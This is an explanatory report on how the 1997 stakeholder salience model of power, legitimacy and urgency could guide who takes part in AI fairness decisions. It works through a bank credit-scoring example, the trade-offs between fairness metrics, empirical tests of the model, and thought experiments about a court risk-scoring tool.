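# Stakeholder salience frameworks for choosing who shapes AI fairness decisions

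## AI fairness decisions and the question of who takes part

The field of AI fairness studies how automated systems treat different people and what to change when they treat people unequally without good reason. It matters most where a system ranks, scores or refuses people, as in lending, hiring, university admission and pretrial detention. A formula can measure how differently two groups fare, but people have to choose which groups to compare, which formula to use and how large a difference to accept. Each of these choices is a fairness decision, meaning a choice that determines how an AI system treats different people.

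In most organisations, AI experts make the decisions about fairness. Many researchers want others to take part, above all affected people, meaning those a system makes or informs decisions about and anyone else it affects. But a single scoring model can affect millions of people, and no organisation can consult them all, so somebody must first choose who takes part. The salience model, developed in management theory in 1997 for a similar problem, sorts a firm's stakeholders by their power, their legitimacy and the urgency of their claims. Some researchers have applied it to AI projects.

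### A bank and its fairness decisions

Suppose a US bank wants to build a credit-scoring model that uses facts such as employment and credit history to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan. The bank will lend to people who score above a cut-off. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar credit-rating case, describes the usual decisions as whom to protect (the choice of features), how to protect them (the choice of fairness metric) and to what extent (the choice of threshold). Before making these decisions, the bank must decide whether to build the model at all, and afterwards it must decide what remedy to offer when the model is wrong.

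Deciding to build a model involves choosing its goal, the actions it will inform and the data it will learn from. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender's goal may simply be profit, and someone who objects to that goal will not accept a model that serves it well, whatever its fairness metrics show. The lender also chooses which actions to consider. If it considers only granting or denying a loan, a metric can show whether it spreads those decisions evenly, but not whether a longer loan at a lower rate would have served people better than either. The choice of data matters too. Some immigrant communities have historically borrowed and repaid outside the banks, so a model that learns only from formal loans will understate how reliably their members repay.

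Next the bank must choose which features to protect. US credit law lists several, including race, sex, age and marital status. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting these features from the data does not protect anyone, because other features can stand in for them. The bank must also decide whether to check combinations of features, for example by treating Black women as a group of their own. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed employment suits that Black women lost because courts found no sex discrimination if white women had not suffered the same treatment, and no race discrimination if Black men had not. The bank may also want to check features that the law leaves out, such as being a foreign worker.

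Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 fairness metrics, with more than 20 in wide use, and report that experts often apply one metric to every protected feature. Most of the debate about lending concerns two of these metrics. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

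The threshold is the largest gap the bank will accept before it calls a result unfair. Practitioners commonly allow a difference of ten percentage points between groups, or require the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the ten-point limit as a research convention and the 80% rule as the federal job discrimination agency's guideline, which US credit law does not adopt. The bank can therefore choose its own threshold for loans, though people often mistake the 80% figure for law.

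The bank has more freedom to decide which unequal outcomes to tolerate than it had a year ago. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, used to apply an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The bureau removed the test from its regulation on April 22, 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders can still face claims based on effects under federal housing law and the laws of several states, and courts may interpret the credit statute differently from the bureau, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell. Still, the federal credit regulation no longer holds the bank responsible for unequal outcomes alone, so more now depends on the judgment of the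 people inside it.

The remedy for errors is the decision discussed least in technical work on fairness. The bank can see from its accounts when it has lent to someone who defaults, but no record shows when it has refused someone who would have repaid, because that person never had a loan to repay. If the bank corrects only the mistakes it notices, it will therefore catch only the ones that cost it money. To find the others, it would have to look for them, for example by offering a human review to anyone it refuses or by taking a second look at every applicant just under the cut-off. Both take staff time, and someone has to decide that the benefit to applicants justifies it.

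### What each metric costs, and whom

The choice of fairness metric is more than a technical one, because even a perfectly accurate model can satisfy one metric and fail another. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan of the same size, and 60 people in A and 30 in B would repay it. A bank with a perfectly accurate model approves exactly those 90 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the bank satisfies equal opportunity. But it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

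The bank can equalise approval rates by approving 45 applicants from each group. It must then reject 15 people in A who would have repaid. Group B has only 30 creditworthy applicants, so the bank knowingly lends to 15 people there who will default. This satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, because the bank approves 75% of the creditworthy people in A and 100% of those in B.

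Setting both rates at forty-five is only one way to make them equal. The bank could instead raise B's rate to A's or lower A's to B's, which would change who bears the burden.

| Approved in A and B | Gap in approval rates | Creditworthy people refused in A | Loans that default in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 30 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 40 | 10 points | 10 | 10 | 20 |
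| 45 and 45 | none | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 and 60 | none | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 and 30 | none | 30 | 0 | 30 |

All three ways of closing the gap produce 30 errors. With 30 approvals in each group, 30 creditworthy people in A are refused loans, and the bank loses their business. With 60 in each, 30 borrowers in B take on debts they cannot pay, and the bank loses money on their loans. The threshold for an acceptable gap matters as much as the metric here. Approving 50 people in A and 40 in B is exactly at the limit of both common conventions, a ten-point difference and a ratio of 80%, and reduces the errors from 30 to 20. In this example, each percentage point of gap that the bank accepts prevents one error.

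Hardt and colleagues regard numbers like these as a decisive mark against demographic parity, since it forbids even a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates. They also note that a careless lender can satisfy it by choosing well in A and at random in B, so long as the percentages match. Equal opportunity is their alternative, and its main attraction appears when the model is imperfect. Say it recognises 54 of the 60 creditworthy people in A, or 90%, but only 18 of the 30 in B, or 60%. To bring B up to 90% the bank must approve 27 of them, and with the same model it can do so only by lowering B's cut-off and accepting more defaults. The cost of the model's weakness moves from creditworthy people in B to the bank, which is the party able to improve the model. (The bank could also cut A down to 36 approvals of creditworthy people. The definition permits it.)

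Equal approval rates can also be criticised from the borrower's side. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, reports the view that they suit lending poorly because a default hurts the borrower more than the institution. On that view, approval does not help the 15 extra borrowers in B.

I think this is a good reason not to adopt demographic parity by default, but it does not close the question.

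The calculation takes the 60 and the 30 as given. If fewer people in B can repay because past discrimination left them with lower wages and less wealth, equal opportunity does not reduce that difference, and someone who wants lending to narrow it may accept some defaults. Some refusals also matter more than others. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues compare a person who needs a loan for education with one who wants a holiday home. The table counts refusals and defaults but doesn't show how to weigh them against each other. A shareholder, a creditworthy applicant in A and a struggling borrower in B would each weigh them differently, so it matters who chooses the weights.

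### The people around the bank

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI experts or regulators currently decide how fairness is assessed, with no clear guidelines for choosing a metric and no unified standard for thresholds. Without such guidance, legal requirements and organisational habits shape these decisions. A few studies have asked lay people to make them instead of experts, but in ordinary practice lay people have almost no way to take part.

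Seven parties have a stake in the bank's model. The risk director approves the cut-off and is accountable for loan losses. The data scientists make many small choices that nobody else sees when they build the model and compute the metrics. The shareholders own the bank and want a return. The regulator can examine the bank and penalise it.

The consumer group has no authority over the bank, but it has lawyers and access to the press. Such groups already try to shape fairness decisions. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued over the CFPB's new rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If they win, the effects test will return and give every lender a reason to examine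 gaps in its lending.

The last party is people with thin credit files, meaning their payment history is too limited or too old for a standard score. Unlike the refused applicants, who at least know that the bank turned them down, they never apply for a loan and do not know that the bank scores them.

That can happen through prescreening. As the US Federal Trade Commission's leaflet *Prescreened Credit and Insurance Offers* explains, a lender sets criteria, such as a minimum credit score, and a credit reporting company supplies a list of the people in its database who meet them. Those people receive an offer, while anyone who falls short receives no letter and so has no refusal to contest. Standard models leave many thin files unscored, but other models, possibly including the bank's new one, may score them.

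Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 9.8% of US adults, about 25 million people, had a credit record too stale or too sparse to score in December 2020. Another 2.7%, or 7 million, had no credit record at all. (The often-quoted figure of 26 million adults without a record was for 2010, and the correction roughly halves it.) These people appear among the 200 applicants in the calculation only if they apply. The bank could satisfy any fairness metric on its applicants while its prescreening passed over most of group B.

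### Who is a stakeholder, and who gets a say

All seven parties are stakeholders under the wide definition that the management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave in 1984, which covers any person or group that can affect, or is affected by, what an organisation sets out to achieve. An AI system can have stakeholders in the same sense. The narrow definition, which dates from a 1963 Stanford Research Institute memorandum, covers only those on whom an organisation depends for its survival.

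Under the narrow definition, the bank's stakeholders are its shareholders, the regulator, key staff, and the depositors and borrowers who keep it in business. The definition leaves out refused applicants, since the bank turns away 110 of its 200 applicants with the perfect model and still stays in business. The definition also leaves out people who never apply and quite possibly the consumer group. This is a serious defect for fairness decisions, because the people who bear the errors are largely people the bank can do without.

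Freeman's definition of a stakeholder covers refused loan applicants, but it is so broad that it excludes few people. A party qualifies if it affects the bank or is affected by it, however slightly. That includes a refused applicant's brother who was counting on help with his own repayments, a rival lender who takes on the refused applicants, and a shopkeeper whose customers can no longer borrow. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), who introduced the salience model in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, start from Freeman's definition to avoid excluding anyone arbitrarily, but they concede that the broad view is "bewilderingly complex for managers to apply".

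They resolve this by separating the question of who the stakeholders are from the question of whose claims get priority. They call this priority salience, which they define as the degree to which managers give priority to competing stakeholder claims. Their theory aims to explain which stakeholders managers do attend to, and they expressly decline to argue that managers should attend to one class of stakeholder over another.

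Giving a group's claims priority in a fairness decision is different from giving the group a say in it. The risk director might take refused applicants' claims very seriously, and order a review of every refusal near the cut-off, without speaking to any of them. People can also have a say without their claims getting priority. When the CFPB invited public comment on its proposal to drop the effects test, it received roughly 64,500 responses, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell. It then adopted the rule as proposed.

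## Power, legitimacy and urgency in the 1997 salience model

The salience model grew out of an argument over what Freeman called "The Principle of Who or What Really Counts". By the mid-1990s management scholars had produced more than two dozen definitions of a stakeholder, and Mitchell and colleagues complained that nobody agreed on the principle behind them. They asked who the stakeholders are, which needs a normative theory of why managers should consider some parties and not others, and whose claims get priority, which needs a descriptive theory of how managers behave.

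In the 1997 salience model, anyone with at least one of power, legitimacy and urgency is a stakeholder, and the more of these attributes managers see in a party, the more priority they give its claims. The model's normative part is much less developed than its descriptive part. Mitchell and colleagues simply assume that the three attributes identify the parties managers should attend to.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted to separate claimants from influencers, whom earlier definitions had tended to run together. A claimant has a legal, moral or presumed claim on the firm, while an influencer can change what the firm does. For example, a newspaper that could embarrass a bank over its lending has influence but no claim, while a creditworthy applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses has a claim but no influence. Scholars who defined stakeholders narrowly mostly looked for legitimate claims,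 and those who defined them broadly mostly looked for power over the firm. Mitchell and colleagues thought managers needed to watch for both, partly because a powerful group with no legitimate claim can disrupt a firm so badly that it can no longer meet the legitimate claims of others.

### Defining the three attributes

Power and legitimacy came from existing theories of the firm. Agency theory, which studies how owners control the managers who act for them, implies that managers attend to whoever can reward or punish them. Resource dependence theory implies that they attend to whoever controls something the firm needs. In institutional theory, a firm's survival depends on its standing under accepted norms, which gives managers reason to attend to legitimate stakeholders. Mitchell and colleagues found that such theories explained much about power or legitimacy, but never both, and that none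 focused mainly on urgency.

A party has **power** in a relationship when it can get its way despite resistance. The model classifies power by the resource behind it, using categories from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Coercive power rests on force, violence or restraint, or on the threat of force. Material power, which Etzioni called utilitarian, rests on goods, services and money. Symbolic power, which he called normative, rests on prestige, esteem and acceptance. The bank's shareholders have material power because they can withdraw their money, and a consumer group that reporters trust has symbolic power.

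Lawsuits are harder to classify by type of power. Mitchell and colleagues treat a wrongful-dismissal suit as material power, but *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019), a review of 57 articles on the model, classifies litigation as coercive power. A consumer group with good lawyers has power under either classification, so its stakeholder class stays the same. The disagreement matters more to researchers studying which kind of power influences managers most.

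The model uses sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of **legitimacy**, a general perception that what an entity does is desirable or proper under shared norms, values and beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this definition is imprecise and hard to measure. Individuals, organisations and societies can judge the same stakeholder differently, so a complaint that most of the public accepts may seem improper to people inside the bank.

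Suchman's definition of legitimacy concerns actions, but Mitchell and colleagues also apply the term to a stakeholder's standing in society, its relationship with the firm and its claim. A stakeholder can be legitimate in one of these respects but not in another. For example, workers who sabotage a production line over a fair complaint have a proper claim but are acting improperly, and the model includes only a single judgement of their legitimacy. Khurram and colleagues describe later work that treats the legitimacy of the stakeholder, the claim and the behaviour separately.

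A party can have either legitimacy or power without the other. Minority shareholders in a closely held company have a legitimate stake but can rarely force the majority to do anything. A corporate raider has plenty of power, but the managers he means to replace don't see him as legitimate. When a party has both, the model follows Max Weber in calling the combination authority.

**Urgency** requires a claim to be both time-sensitive, meaning that the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable, and critical, meaning that the claim or the relationship matters a great deal to the stakeholder. A loan applicant who will lose a house on Friday without the loan has an urgent claim. Someone who is merely curious about a loan decision may want an answer today, but has nothing at stake. A family with its life savings in the bank has a lot at stake but usually no deadline.

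Mitchell and colleagues list four things that can make a relationship critical to a stakeholder. The stakeholder may own assets that would lose value outside the relationship, feel attached to it, expect wages or something else of value from it, or have something at risk in it. Having something at risk is close to harm, which a later version of the model treats as a separate attribute.

### Seven classes and the nonstakeholder

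A party either has or lacks each of the three attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency), which gives eight combinations. Seven are classes of stakeholder, and the eighth, with no attributes, is the nonstakeholder. The examples below come from the 1997 paper, except the last, which uses the bank.

| Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class | Predicted priority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Dormant | Low | Dismissed employees who could sue or go on the radio but have not |
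| No | Yes | No | Discretionary | Low | A soup kitchen that receives a company's donations |
| No | No | Yes | Demanding | Low | A lone picketer who blames a chemical firm for the coming end of the world |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dominant | Moderate | Owners and large creditors with seats on the board |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dependent | Moderate | Local residents after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska |
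| Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous | Moderate | Car workers who weld drink cans to engine blocks in protest |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive | High | Shareholders of IBM and General Motors in 1993, as the value of their shares plummeted |
| No | No | No | Nonstakeholder | None | A shopkeeper whose customers can no longer borrow, if the bank's managers see no claim there |

The model's central proposition is that a party's salience rises with the number of attributes managers perceive it to have. Mitchell and colleagues reason that because managers are short of time, they may do nothing about a party with one attribute, or may not even notice it. A party with two attributes expects something from the firm and acts on that expectation, so managers engage with it more. Managers have little choice but to attend to a party with all three.

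The model is narrower than Freeman's definition, which covers the shopkeeper in the table even if he has no power, legitimacy or urgency. In the model, he needs at least one of these attributes to count as a stakeholder. Mitchell and colleagues still allow that people with none of them could become stakeholders, calling them "nonstakeholders or potential stakeholders".

Mitchell, Agle and Wood were uneasy about the dangerous class, stakeholders with power and urgency but no legitimacy, because it seemed to grant saboteurs and terrorists some standing. They kept it, arguing that managers cannot prepare for a threat they haven't identified, and they distinguished identifying such a party from acknowledging its claim.

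Counting attributes only partly ranks the seven classes. Of the 21 possible pairs, it ranks 15 and leaves six unranked because both classes have the same number of attributes. One unranked pair is dominant and dependent stakeholders, who at the bank might be a shareholder with no pressing complaint and a refused applicant with a deadline and a fair case. Predicting whose view of fairness will prevail there requires knowing whether power counts for more than urgency, which the proposition does not specify.

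Treating each attribute as either present or absent is also a simplification, as Mitchell and colleagues concede, because each comes in degrees. A consumer group with one lawyer has less power over the bank than a federal regulator does, but the typology classifies both simply as having power.

### Perception, change and borrowed power

A stakeholder's class depends on what managers perceive, so it can change even when the stakeholder's own situation doesn't. The applicant who will lose a house on Friday, for example, has an urgent claim but no power. If the risk director thinks her complaint is legitimate, she is a dependent stakeholder and can expect moderate priority. If he thinks the score has settled the matter, she is a demanding stakeholder, a class the 1997 paper compares to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" of managers.

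Managers and stakeholders can both misjudge a stakeholder's claim or power. People living near a nuclear plant that is about to melt down have a serious claim on it, but they cannot press that claim if they do not know about the danger. A party may also have power without realising it, or realise it and choose not to act. Managers who misjudge stakeholders can lose their jobs, as top managers at IBM, General Motors and several other large companies did in 1993 after responding too little to angry shareholders. Mitchell and colleagues class those shareholders as definitive stakeholders by that point.

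Stakeholders can also gain or lose attributes. A dominant shareholder becomes definitive when a fall in the share price makes their claim urgent, which Mitchell and colleagues expect to be the most common route to the definitive class. A stakeholder without power can get there through an ally. After the Exxon Valdez spill, local residents had urgent and legitimate claims against Exxon but could not enforce them. They became definitive stakeholders when the state government and the courts took up those claims.

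The longest example in the 1997 paper is the African National Congress (ANC) and its dealings with multinationals in South Africa. The ANC began as a demanding stakeholder, with an urgent claim that the country's rulers regarded as illegitimate. It became dangerous when it turned to coercion. It then gave up coercion and won legitimacy abroad, which made it dependent. Foreign investors who took up its cause supplied the power it lacked. A few paragraphs earlier, Mitchell and colleagues give a shorter account, in which the "dangerous" ANC became definitive by winning free elections. The two accounts differ on when the ANC gained legitimacy and whether it had to give up power first. The classes are flexible enough to fit either account once the outcome is known, so such histories illustrate the model without testing it.

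The drawback of borrowing power is that the ally decides how to use it. If the consumer group takes up the cause of the bank's refused applicants, it will choose which complaints to bring and when to settle. Khurram and colleagues similarly distinguish the source of a claim from its support, giving the example of a charity that campaigns against child labour with power borrowed from stronger backers. Because the 1997 model rates each stakeholder separately, some researchers would go further and measure the salience of whole coalitions.

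### Tests of the central proposition

Two of the model's creators, Agle and Mitchell, tested it with Sonnenfeld in *Who matters to CEOs?* (1999). They surveyed the chief executives of 80 large US firms, drawn from about 650 that an investment adviser rated for social performance, and found strong support for the link between the three attributes and salience. In *Stakeholders, Social Responsibility, and Performance*, their introduction to the same journal issue, Harrison and Freeman (1999) considered the sample smaller than ideal. They also noted that the researchers had checked for bias from executives who did not reply, and that archival data could not have shown what chief executives perceive.

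Thijssens, Bollen and Hassink (2015), in *Secondary Stakeholder Influence on CSR Disclosure*, report that in the 1999 survey legitimacy and urgency were significantly related to the priority given to shareholders, while power, legitimacy and urgency were all significantly related to the priority given to communities. Shareholders, employees and customers ranked above governments and communities overall. The survey also covered seven personal values, some self-regarding and some concerned with others. According to Khurram and colleagues, these values did not change the link between the attributes and salience.

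The same executive rated both a group's attributes and its salience, and someone who already thinks a group important may rate it highly on everything. A larger sample would not fix this. *Investors pushing for sustainability* gives a reason to take the problem seriously. In 40 interviews with investor relations staff, sustainability officers and board members about investors' environmental and social requests, it finds that how urgent a firm considers a request depends on whether the firm intends to respond. If that holds more widely, some of the correlation between urgency and salience exists because priority raises perceived urgency, the reverse of the model's assumption.

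Other surveys have the same limitation. Fernández Gago and Nieto Antolín (2004), in *Stakeholder salience in corporate environmental strategy*, asked environmental managers at 277 Spanish manufacturers about all three attributes and about salience, and again found the attributes correlated with salience. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the 1999 survey with managers of small businesses, and their results only partly matched the earlier ones.

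*Who or What Really Counts in a Firm's Stakeholder Environment* (Boesso and Kumar, 2007) illustrates how much the wording of survey questions matters. In the study, 130 managers in the United States and 114 in Italy rated five stakeholder groups on seven-point scales. The survey's example of power was the ability to apply direct economic reward or punishment, which leaves out coercive and symbolic power. Its example of urgency was a group that actively pursues claims the company sees as very important. The 1997 definition requires the claim to be important to the stakeholder, and asking whether it is important to the company comes close to asking about salience itself.

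They then calculated salience by multiplying the three ratings, so the finding that salience rises with the attributes follows from the arithmetic and does not test the proposition. Multiplication also gives balanced ratings a higher score than uneven ratings with the same sum. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give 27, while ratings of 7, 1 and 1 give 7.

Their data on company reporting are more useful. The managers also rated how far their firms addressed each group's concerns in voluntary disclosures, which are those that accounting rules do not require. Power combined with legitimacy was the strongest predictor of these ratings for nine of the ten pairings of group and country, all except environmental and community groups in Italy. The managers were rating their own firms' disclosures, so this test also has the problem of relying on a single source. Perceptions did differ between countries.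 US managers gave labour unions an average of 2.5 for power, the lowest of the five groups, and Italian managers gave them 5.2, the highest.

Thijssens and colleagues took 199 large listed companies from a research database used by investors and looked at the environmental campaign groups each company faced, without using managers' opinions. A company scored on power if its own documents or the press reported contact with such a group. Its urgency score depended on how many of seven kinds of environmental controversy, such as water pollution, it had been involved in. Its legitimacy score depended on how many of three formal arrangements it had: an environmental department, an environmental management system and a procedure for consulting environmental stakeholders. As a proxy for salience, they used the share of 47 items of environmental information that the company had made public.

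Power, legitimacy and urgency were each related to disclosure when examined separately. When all three were analysed together, only legitimacy was directly linked to disclosure, while power and urgency were linked indirectly, through legitimacy. This held after accounting for company size, industry, country type and environmental performance.

The result is ambiguous because the measure of legitimacy describes the company. A firm with an environmental department has staff to compile environmental information, whatever its managers think of campaigners. A firm with a formal management system also has more to disclose, because the 47 items include a category on such systems. Thijssens and colleagues may therefore have found, in part, that organised companies publish more.

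### Which attribute counts most

These studies differ on which attribute matters most, as does the wider literature. Khurram and colleagues cite the 1999 survey as evidence that urgency is among the best predictors of salience. They contrast it with a study of two committees that organised large sporting events, where power came first, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. In that study, material power had more effect than coercive or symbolic power. Thijssens and colleagues mention a study of environmental issues in which company representatives saw only parties with institutional power, such as regulators, as significantly salient.

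The type of organisation may explain some of this. Khurram and colleagues suggest that legitimacy could weigh more in a non-profit and material power more in a business. Jones, Felps and Bigley had already argued in 2007 that a company's culture changes the model's predictions. They describe five cultures, from pure self-interest to concern for all stakeholders' interests, and expect power to have more effect in self-regarding companies and moral legitimacy more in those that care about others. On this account, whether a bank puts its shareholder or its refused applicant first depends on its culture, so two banks with identical applicants could settle the same fairness decision differently. A result from one company is therefore a poor guide to another.

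The review by Khurram and colleagues gives the broadest view of the evidence. They searched more than a thousand journals, found over 700 articles and kept 57 that developed the model further or used it to identify or prioritise stakeholders. Thirteen of these examined the central proposition at a single point in time, through surveys, case studies or archives, and on the whole they supported it. The review is narrative and does not pool the results, so it gives no average strength for the link between attributes and salience.

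The evidence on change over time is much weaker. Another 14 articles addressed how salience changes, but Khurram and colleagues judge them to be far from real dynamic analysis. Most followed particular stakeholders through a particular issue without testing whether priority rose and fell with the attributes. Khurram and colleagues found only one study that tested this over time, by two of the review's own three authors. It supported the model but relied on a series of snapshots. The claim that stakeholders gain priority as they gain attributes is central to the 1997 paper, and it still rests largely on examples like Exxon Valdez and the ANC.

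Researchers also disagree about the list of attributes. Some critics would stop using urgency to identify stakeholders, because they think urgency alone should not make someone a stakeholder. Others would add proximity, frequency of contact, status or organisation. Organisation, meaning that people have formed a body to act together, matters for fairness decisions because refused applicants are scattered and usually do not know one another. A fair complaint shared by thousands of them may reach the bank as a few separate letters.

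All three creators of the model returned to it in *Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021). They sorted the contributions of the most influential later papers, compared the open issues of 1997 with those at the time of writing, and used citations to map how research on the subject had developed. Their review shows that the model has had considerable influence, and Khurram and colleagues counted more than 12,600 citations by March 2019. Citations do not show whether the attributes predict what managers do, and the individual tests remain better evidence of that.

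### Measuring the attributes from company data

Surveys are slow, and managers seldom repeat them. Gibadullin and Alekseev (2026), in *Operationalizing Stakeholder Salience Through Business Intelligence Metrics in IT Projects*, propose to estimate the attributes from figures that technology companies already collect. They choose different indicators for each kind of stakeholder, including these:

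| Stakeholder | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Share of revenue, cost of switching to a rival | Satisfaction scores, app store rating | Rising departures, a surge in support requests |
| Business clients | Contract value | Whether service met the contract, joint development work | More frequent complaints to senior staff |
| Regulators | Largest possible penalty, licensing authority | Legal mandate | More inquiries and enforcement actions |
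| Internal teams | Headcount, share of budget | Scarcity of skills, importance of the role | Growing backlog, risk of resignations |
| Infrastructure partners | The company's dependence on them | Contract terms, compliance with standards | Price or policy changes |

A company would keep a register of stakeholders with starting scores based partly on expert judgment, and show the indicators on a dashboard. It would send alerts when an indicator crosses a limit, such as when more than 5% of users leave in a month or a regulator that normally inquires once a year does so more than once in a quarter. Managers would also rehearse bad scenarios, such as losing a major client, every three or six months.

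Gibadullin and Alekseev's main example is a Russian maker of plastic products with about 150 employees, which was installing new sales and production software. They scored seven groups from 1 to 5 on power, legitimacy and urgency. The production workers got 4, 4 and 5, a total of 13, the same as the three co-owners. Gibadullin and Alekseev credit the scores with exposing a deadlock between dealers who wanted an online portal and workers who resisted entering production data. The company probably did not need scores to find the deadlock, since the workers' resistance was organised and seven of them had resigned within six months.

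The scores also do little to separate the groups into types. No group scored below 3 on any attribute, so a cut-off at the middle of the scale would make all seven definitive. The other example is the messaging company Telegram, which raised about $1.7 billion for a blockchain project and in 2020 agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors after the US securities regulator intervened. Gibadullin and Alekseev argue that a dashboard would have shown the regulator's enforcement actions building up. They chose the case because the regulator was so clearly a definitive stakeholder, and they worked backwards from a known result, so the case cannot show how many false alarms such a system would raise. They do not present the plastics example as a long-term validation either.

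The proposal adds repeated measurement. A company that recorded these figures and its managers' decisions every month would produce the kind of data that tests of the model's claims about change over time have lacked. It could also check its managers' impressions against the record.

Of the three attributes, legitimacy loses the most of its 1997 meaning when translated into indicators. An app store rating measures what users think of the company, whereas the 1997 definition concerns whether others think the users' claim is proper. For the production workers, the main indicator of legitimacy was that the company would need four to six months to replace them, but being hard to replace is a source of power. Including it under legitimacy counts the same bargaining position twice, which favors groups that are hard to replace over those that are easy to replace.

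The choice of data also determines which stakeholders a company notices. The indicators cover users, clients, regulators, staff and partners, but not people affected by a system they do not use. A refused applicant brings the bank no revenue, has no account to close and may never contact its support desk. Someone passed over in the bank's prescreening does not leave an application. Both would score close to zero on a dashboard like this one, however strong their claims.

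## Hard cases for the three attributes

The salience model predicts whose claims managers will put first. A court or bank choosing people to shape a fairness decision wants to know whose claims it should put first, and power, legitimacy and urgency can help only if they also identify those people. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) uses invented cases to test definitions of a stakeholder, including one drawn from the 1997 attributes.

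Ajmani and colleagues build all their cases around a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which judges consult when sentencing. It resembles COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in Wisconsin courts. Journalists audited COMPAS in 2016 and found that it predicted future crime unevenly by race. Ajmani and colleagues keep the tool fixed and change only the social role of a person who might have a stake in it. They then apply a definition and check whether that person qualifies. When a definition leads by valid steps to an absurd answer, they conclude that the definition is at fault. As they point out, the method cannot reveal what real defendants or prison owners think. It also depends on readers agreeing about what is absurd.

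### The prison owner and the alien legislator

The first definition they test comes from value-sensitive design, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* describes as an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology. It recognises two kinds of stakeholder. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology or, according to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, with its output. Indirect stakeholders don't interact with either, but the technology still affects them. For the court tool, judges are direct stakeholders and a defendant's children are indirect ones.

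Ajmani and colleagues turn this into two premises. A person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or it affects them, and designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder. For a tool that predicts reoffending, a judge clearly counts as a stakeholder. So does the owner of a for-profit prison, because overprediction could send more people to prison and raise his income. Most people would be reluctant to invite him to a discussion of values, given how much harm the pursuit of profit has done in prisons, but the definition gives no grounds for excluding him.

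Legislators have the opposite problem. They make policy on such tools but do not use them, and the tools seldom affect them. Counting legislators as affected because a tool might anger voters whose support they want would leave out a legislator elected for life. If they count because any of them might one day stand trial, a corrupt legislator has a stronger claim than an honest one. To end this argument, Ajmani and colleagues invent a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected but who lives light years away and is indifferent to what happens here. The definition excludes this legislator because the tool cannot affect it at all, yet many people would still say that an elected lawmaker's view should count.

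The second premise is open to challenge. The University of Washington's *Glossary* of value-sensitive design describes stakeholder analysis as identifying whom a technology might reasonably affect, and how. A designer could do that for the prison owner, and learn who profits from false alarms, without asking his opinion. Value-sensitive design also lets designers single out key stakeholders, the people a technology significantly affects. But the effect on the owner's income is significant too, and the approach leaves designers to decide who counts as key. Ajmani and colleagues object mainly to this lack of a standard, and their objection holds even if the second premise is too strong.

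### Testing legitimacy by itself

Ajmani and colleagues then look to the 1997 model for a better boundary. They describe all three attributes, using a researcher rushing to finish a paper on reoffending as an example of someone with only urgency, but they test only legitimacy. Under their definition, taken from the business ethicist Robert Phillips, a person is a legitimate stakeholder if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. This excludes the prison owner, because the system owes him only what it owes everyone and he is not a client who pays for it, but includes the legislator, because voters chose the legislator to make policy. They conclude that legitimacy fixes both faults.

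Both results are less secure than that. The owner fails to qualify partly because his company did not buy the tool. If it had, say to decide which inmates to house together, he would meet the contractual half of the definition and gain the standing it was supposed to deny him. The argument for the legislator has a gap. An election gives a lawmaker authority over the tool, but the definition requires an obligation owed to the lawmaker. A further premise could connect the two, for instance that developers owe it to the public to heed the people the public elects. That is a sensible reason to listen to legislators, but the obligation is still to the voters.

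The 1997 model, by contrast, bases legitimacy on perception and counts anyone with a single attribute as a stakeholder. The last column of the table applies this model to the same people, assuming that the prison company can lobby the state that runs the courts.

| Person | Value-sensitive design | Legitimacy as an obligation | Class in the full 1997 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | In | In, if the court has a contract for the tool | Dominant (power and legitimacy) |
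| Prison owner | In | Out | Dormant (power) |
| Alien legislator | Out | In, according to Ajmani and colleagues | Dominant (power and legitimacy) |
| Defendant awaiting sentence | In | In | Dependent (legitimacy and urgency) |

The full model counts the prison owner as a stakeholder again, and he can move into a higher class. Suppose half his beds are empty and a loan payment is due. His claim is now urgent, which makes him a "dangerous" stakeholder with two attributes. The defendant also has two, so the model predicts moderate priority for both. If court officials also consider a lawful prison business legitimate, the owner has all three attributes and ranks above the defendant.

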